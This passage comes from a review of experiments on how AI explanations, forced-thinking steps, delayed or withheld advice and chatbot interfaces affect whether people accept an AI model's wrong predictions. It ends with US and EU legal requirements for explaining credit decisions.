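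An explanation can change which mistakes people make without changing their average accuracy. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 cases. One explanation leads people to accept two more right predictions and two more wrong ones, and another leads them to accept eight more of each. Neither changes average accuracy, but if accepting a wrong prediction means missing a cancer, the second explanation is much more dangerous. Written explanations had this kind of mixed effect in the skin-photograph experiment.

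The same explanation may also both help and harm one person's decisions. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people to judge whether used cars were worth more or less than 15,000 dollars. About half saw how much each feature had contributed to the AI's answer, and they found the AI more transparent than the others did. Finding the AI more transparent was directly associated with giving up fewer correct answers for the AI's wrong ones. But people who found it more transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both were associated with giving up more correct answers.

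The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but measured trust and responsibility with a questionnaire after the task. Some people may have reported more trust because they had already followed the AI. The experiment is therefore better evidence that explanations change how people see an AI than that trust caused the mistakes.

Averages can also combine people who respond very differently. In the study of student dropouts, people with no experience of AI who read text explanations switched to the AI's answer 77 percent of the time when it was right and 73 percent when it was wrong. For people with experience, the figures were 51 and 37 percent. The researchers did not test these subgroup differences statistically, and some of the groups may have been small. Still, a company that tested such an explanation only on its own staff, if they were experienced with AI, could easily miss how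 often newcomers accept the model's mistakes.

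## Showing less, showing it later, or asking first

Designers can shorten an explanation that gives people too much to take in. But people also accept a model's mistakes because they don't stop to think about the answer, and a shorter explanation may not change that. Designers have therefore also tried delaying the advice, making people do some of the work first, and sometimes giving no advice at all.

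### Cutting the explanation

A partial explanation gives some of the reasons for an answer and leaves the person to work out the rest, which is supposed to make them think about the case. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two experiments that tested such explanations. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone received a suggested solution, with a full explanation, a partial one or none.

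People relied less on wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, and least with a full one. Information overload would predict that a partial explanation works better than a full one. The full explanation probably worked best because both tasks are easy to check. People can add up the lengths along a path, or recognise a misspelling once someone points it out. As with the line through the maze, removing part of the explanation probably removed part of the check. Partial explanations might compare better in a task such as loan prediction, where even a full explanation doesn't let people verify the answer.

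A summary shortens the explanation without leaving a gap for the reader to fill. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten logic problems like those in the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right on five of them. One group saw only the AI's answers, another also saw a summary of its reasoning, and a third saw the full reasoning trace and had to press a button to see the answer.

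People did about as well with the summary as with the answer alone, but they trusted the AI more and found it more pleasant to use. They did worse with the full trace than with the answer alone. This seems to be a good argument against long traces, but it conflicts with the small study by Palod and colleagues, in which people judged answers slightly better with a full trace than with a summary.

However, the full traces came from a different model, because GPT-5, which the other two groups used, provides only summaries. The researchers chose problems on which the two models performed equally well, so better answers can't explain the difference. Less readable traces could explain it, and so could the button, since some people may have gone on without looking at the answer. The comparison between the summary and the answer alone is cleaner because both groups used GPT-5, and it showed that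 the extra text raised trust without improving performance. All three groups greatly overestimated how well they had done.

### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed an idea from medicine, where a checklist or a compulsory pause can interrupt a doctor's first impression. Such steps, which they call cognitive forcing functions, are meant to make people think about each AI suggestion instead of deciding once that the AI is generally good and then following it.

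The 199 participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk, saw photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and listed how much each would reduce the carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. For a quarter of the meals, the AI failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. A person could catch this mistake by looking at the photo.

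The researchers tested three ways of making people think:

- they chose an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, and could then change it
- they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion
- they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button

Others saw the suggestion and explanation at once, in some cases with a confidence score when the AI was uncertain, or worked without the AI. These are the percentages of choices in which people picked the right ingredient to remove:

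| Display | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| no AI | 42% | 49% |
| suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% |
| forced-thinking designs | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64 percent of the time if they saw everything at once and 48 percent of the time with the forced-thinking designs. That is a substantial improvement, but people without the AI did far better on the same meals.

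The forced-thinking designs also made almost no difference to accuracy across all the meals, which suggests that people followed good advice less often too. If *x* is accuracy when the AI was right, the figures for people who saw everything at once give:

0.25 × 0.08 + 0.75 × *x* = 0.56

When the AI was right, participants picked the right ingredient about 72 percent of the time, by calculation, and about 67 percent of the time with the forced-thinking designs. These designs are therefore most useful where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

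People rated the forced-thinking designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5) but no more difficult to work with. Across all the designs, people who liked and trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong, which is another reason not to choose a display based on questionnaire ratings. The three forced-thinking designs did not differ reliably from one another, so it's unclear whether a 30-second wait works better than a button.

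Buçinca and colleagues also worried that their designs would mainly help people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy hard thinking. When the AI was wrong, these people got the whole replacement right 11 percent of the time if the design forced them to think and 2 percent if it didn't. For people with a low need for cognition, the figures were 6 and 3 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. But both groups improved by a similar amount on the easier step of finding the ingredient to remove, from 8 to 29 percent and from 9 to 26 percent.

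Forced thinking has since failed in other settings. *AI Watchdog* (2026) mentions a study of 373 people making decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry, in which three forced-thinking designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. One possible reason is that more thought cannot reveal whether a patient will become violent, while people who look at a plate of food again may notice rice they had missed.

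Answering independently before seeing an AI's suggestion can give people little protection against its mistakes. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) had 108 participants answer 20 questions about meal planning for people with diabetes. They answered each question three times, first alone, then with the AI's suggestion, and then with one of six kinds of additional support. The AI was right 77 percent of the time. In 203 cases, participants answered correctly alone and then saw a wrong suggestion. They abandoned their correct answer in 94 of those cases. Overall, the suggestions raised accuracy only from about 65 to 68 percent. No group saw the AI's suggestion before answering, so answering first may still have prevented some mistakes.

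Chen and colleagues give inconsistent accounts of which additional support improved accuracy. In the abstract, they list confidence scores, text explanations and a chart of past performance, but in the results section they report significant gains only for confidence scores and visual explanations. With 18 people per design, neither list is very reliable.

The two accounts do agree that two designs meant to make people reflect brought no clear gain. One design had participants enter their own confidence, and the other had the AI ask them questions about its suggestion. The questions also scored highest on the researchers' index of how much information people had to process, which suggests that prompting reflection can itself add to the load.

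The third apartment experiment also forced people to think by asking for a first estimate, and there the disadvantage of seeing the weights largely disappeared. The success of such steps may depend on whether people can notice something about the case themselves, such as a third bathroom or a missing ingredient, but no experiment has tested this directly. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, adds that researchers have mostly tested these designs in single sessions. People who wait patiently for 30 seconds on the first day may look at their phones instead by the second week.

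### Details on request

A designer can also keep the first screen simple and show more when the user asks for it. Springer and Whittaker (2018) proposed this in *Progressive Disclosure* after two studies of the E-meter, a program that estimates how positive or negative a piece of writing is. The E-meter adds up weights for 600 words, and its estimates are off by an average of about 16 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

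In the first study, 100 people used two versions of the program as they wrote about their own experiences. One showed only a gauge for the whole text. The other also coloured each word according to its weight, to show how the program had reached its estimate. People expected the version with coloured words to be more accurate, but changed their minds after using it. Their comments suggested that the colours were distracting and undermined the simple ideas they had formed about how the program worked.

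After exploring these reactions further in the second study, Springer and Whittaker concluded that users may benefit from simplified feedback at first, partly because it hides possible errors while they learn how the system works. That makes sense if the aim is to keep people using a mood tracker, but it is a bad idea if they have to catch the model's mistakes. Colouring "terribly" red in "terribly happy" shows the user why the estimate is too low, and the user may be right to trust the program less. The two studies led to the proposal to offer details on request but did not test it, so they can't show whether it improves decisions.

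People also see the details only if they ask for them. In Kim and colleagues' study of language-model answers, most participants never opened a source. A seller who hasn't noticed that the apartment has three bathrooms and one bedroom has no reason to click for more about its layout. Showing details on request therefore works better for weights and background, which a curious user will look for, than for a warning about something the user has missed.

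### Explanations in stages

Bo, Hao and Lim's *Incremental XAI* starts with an explanation that works for typical cases, then adds only what changes for unusual ones. They compare this to how physics students learn Newton's laws before relativity.

In their house-price example, each bathroom adds 17,000 dollars to the price of a typical smaller house. For larger houses, each bathroom adds another 51,000, perhaps because of luxury fittings, which makes 68,000 in total. The software builds such an explanation in three steps:

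1. It finds a dividing line, such as a certain floor area, that separates houses the model treats differently.
2. It fits a set of weights to the larger group, the typical houses.
3. It fits additions to those weights for the other group, and sets as many additions as it can to zero.

Two separate explanations with four weights each would give the user eight numbers to learn. If only the weight for bathrooms changes, the staged version gives them five. It also matches the model's behaviour more closely than a single set of four weights for every house.

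The method is a sensible way to deal with limited memory, and the researchers tested how well people used, understood and remembered the explanations. But the software fits the weights to the model's predictions, not to sale prices, so the weights don't reveal the model's mistakes. Because the model in the apartment experiments used the same weights for every apartment, a staged explanation would have put the three-bathroom apartment in the same group as all the others and given the user no hint that it was unusual.

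### Fewer reasons, chosen by comparison

People who ask why something happened often want to know why it happened instead of something else. A contrastive explanation answers that question. A selective explanation gives only the few reasons that matter most. A description of how two cases differ is usually shorter than a full account of either, so contrastive explanations tend to be selective as well.

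Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, compared six styles with lay people. In one of their written scenarios, a bank's AI refuses a 67-year-old retired woman a loan to renovate her home. The explanations differed in what they compared her with and how many reasons they gave:

| Style | Compared with | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| complete | nobody | all |
| counterfactual | the same person if something were different | few |
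| contrast with others | people who got the opposite decision | few |
| contrast with the past | the same person when the decision was the opposite | few |
| short similar case | someone who got the same decision | few |
| full similar case | someone who got the same decision | all |

People did not generally prefer the contrastive styles or understand them best. Their ratings depended on who they were, what the decision was about and how much mental effort the explanation took. The researchers had expected the choice of reasons to matter. A short explanation can be very satisfying if it includes the reason a person had in mind. But if the woman suspects that the bank refused her because of her age, three sentences about her credit history won't resolve that suspicion. A complete explanation is more likely to address it, but also more likely to overwhelm her.

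The participants rated explanations from the point of view of someone affected by a decision but made no decisions themselves, so the study can't show which style helps people catch a wrong prediction. Ahn and colleagues describe mixed results from earlier work. Contrastive explanations improved decisions in an emotion-recognition task, but in another study they did not bring people's trust into line with the AI's performance.

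### Evidence without a recommendation

If people give too much weight to a model's answer, a designer could leave it out and show only the evidence on each side. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, tested this with 375 participants in Germany. They read 20 facts about each of four people and estimated the probability that the person's income was above the median.

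A simple model supplied the advice. One group saw the model's estimate, one saw the facts that counted for and against a high income, and one saw both. A fourth group could click to see the evidence on each side but never saw the estimate. Kornowicz expected this design to work best. A fifth group had no help.

The measure of accuracy was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the estimated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the income is above the median and 0 if it is below. If someone says 80 percent and the income is above the median, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it is below, the score is 0.8² = 0.64. Lower scores are better, and answering 50 percent every time gives 0.25.

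| Display | Brier score | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| no help | 0.200 | 41 |
| model's estimate | 0.173 | 41 |
| evidence | 0.185 | 56 |
| estimate and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The design expected to work best had the lowest average score, although the differences between the groups could be due to chance. People who saw evidence took 10 to 16 seconds longer per case than people without help, but rated the mental effort about the same. In the group that could request evidence, only 57 of 91 people opened the evidence for both sides in all four cases.

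Participants also described how they had decided. Those without help mentioned roughly three facts about the person on average, while those who could request evidence mentioned 1.6, even though the evidence consisted entirely of such facts. Kornowicz suggests that people left some of the thinking to the AI even when it gave them no answer to copy. Some may also have written about the AI instead of the facts because it was a new part of the task.

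The model was only slightly better than people working alone, which left little to gain, and four cases per person make the scores noisy. An earlier experiment by Le and colleagues, which Kornowicz describes, had the opposite result. Evidence for several possible answers improved decisions without taking more time. Its participants sorted houses into three price bands using six features, and saw some evidence without having to ask. Six features are much easier to weigh than twenty, so overload could explain the difference, but the tasks and displays differed in too many other ways to be sure.

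### Withholding advice

A model can also withhold advice when its confidence is low. The model in the earlier example is right on 80 of 100 cases, with a calibrated confidence of 96 percent in half of them and 64 percent in the rest. If it withholds advice on the second half, the user no longer sees 18 of its 20 wrong answers, but she also loses 32 right ones. If she would otherwise have followed every answer, this improves her accuracy only if she can get more than 64 percent of those cases right alone. A specialist might manage that, but a lay user often won't.

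Withholding advice may also affect how people respond to later advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, asked 455 people to make eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. For roughly half of them, the AI gave no advice on two of the earlier decisions. The researchers then compared how often each group switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where everyone received advice.

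| Users' view of their own expertise | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| high | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| lower | 73.4% | 68.1% |

People who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more advice if the AI had sometimes given none, and they found the task less mentally demanding. For everyone else, acceptance fell slightly, though the drop could be due to chance, and mental demand stayed the same. This would fit with confident users finding constant advice tiresome and less confident users depending on it. The effect of withholding advice varied with how people rated their own expertise, but not with their actual accuracy before seeing advice.

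The experiment doesn't test whether withholding some advice improves the rest, which is the main reason to withhold it. All the advice was good, and Wolczynski and colleagues withheld it at random, although they told participants that the AI would give advice when it could be useful. They did this to separate people's reactions to silence from the effects of better advice. A lower acceptance rate isn't necessarily bad, since each decision had two good options and some people switched from one to the other. For lay users, the result is mostly a reason not to assume that less advice will feel like less work.

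### Asking a chatbot or reading a dashboard

A dashboard shows many charts and figures at once, while a chatbot reduces clutter by showing only the answer to the last question. But chatbot users have to know what to ask and keep track of earlier answers.

Figliè and colleagues compared the two with 134 people who make decisions in manufacturing. Each used either a chatbot or a dashboard to complete three tasks with the same kind of factory data. These are the average accuracy scores, as percentages of the maximum:

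| Task | Chatbot | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| easy | 93.3% | 85.7% |
| medium | 86.6% | 82.7% |
| hard | 47.0% | 50.2% |

The chatbot was clearly better only on the easy task. Its users also reported less mental work, but this advantage shrank on the harder tasks. A complicated decision requires people to compare many figures, which a dashboard keeps in view. But the hardest task always came last, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results.

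These participants knew their industry, but some rated their own data literacy as low. That group scored 12 points higher with the chatbot than with the dashboard, while the rest showed no reliable difference. This is encouraging for lay users, though the planned comparison between people with high and low data literacy narrowly failed to support it. The chatbot also gave people access to factory data rather than a prediction to accept or reject. Easier access to answers could help someone find the building fee, or it could make them more likely to accept a wrong estimate without looking at the fee.

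### What the law asks for

Legal rules already shorten the explanations some lay people receive. In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must be able to give the main specific reasons. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, sets no number but advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

The Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar view in case C-203/22, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. EU data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions. The court ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The customer has to be able to understand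 which of her data the company used and how. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

Both texts concern what to tell someone after a decision, so that she can understand it, correct a mistake in her records or challenge the outcome. Neither is evidence about decision accuracy. A loan officer has to decide whether to accept the model's prediction, and four well-chosen reasons may not help him see that the prediction is wrong.
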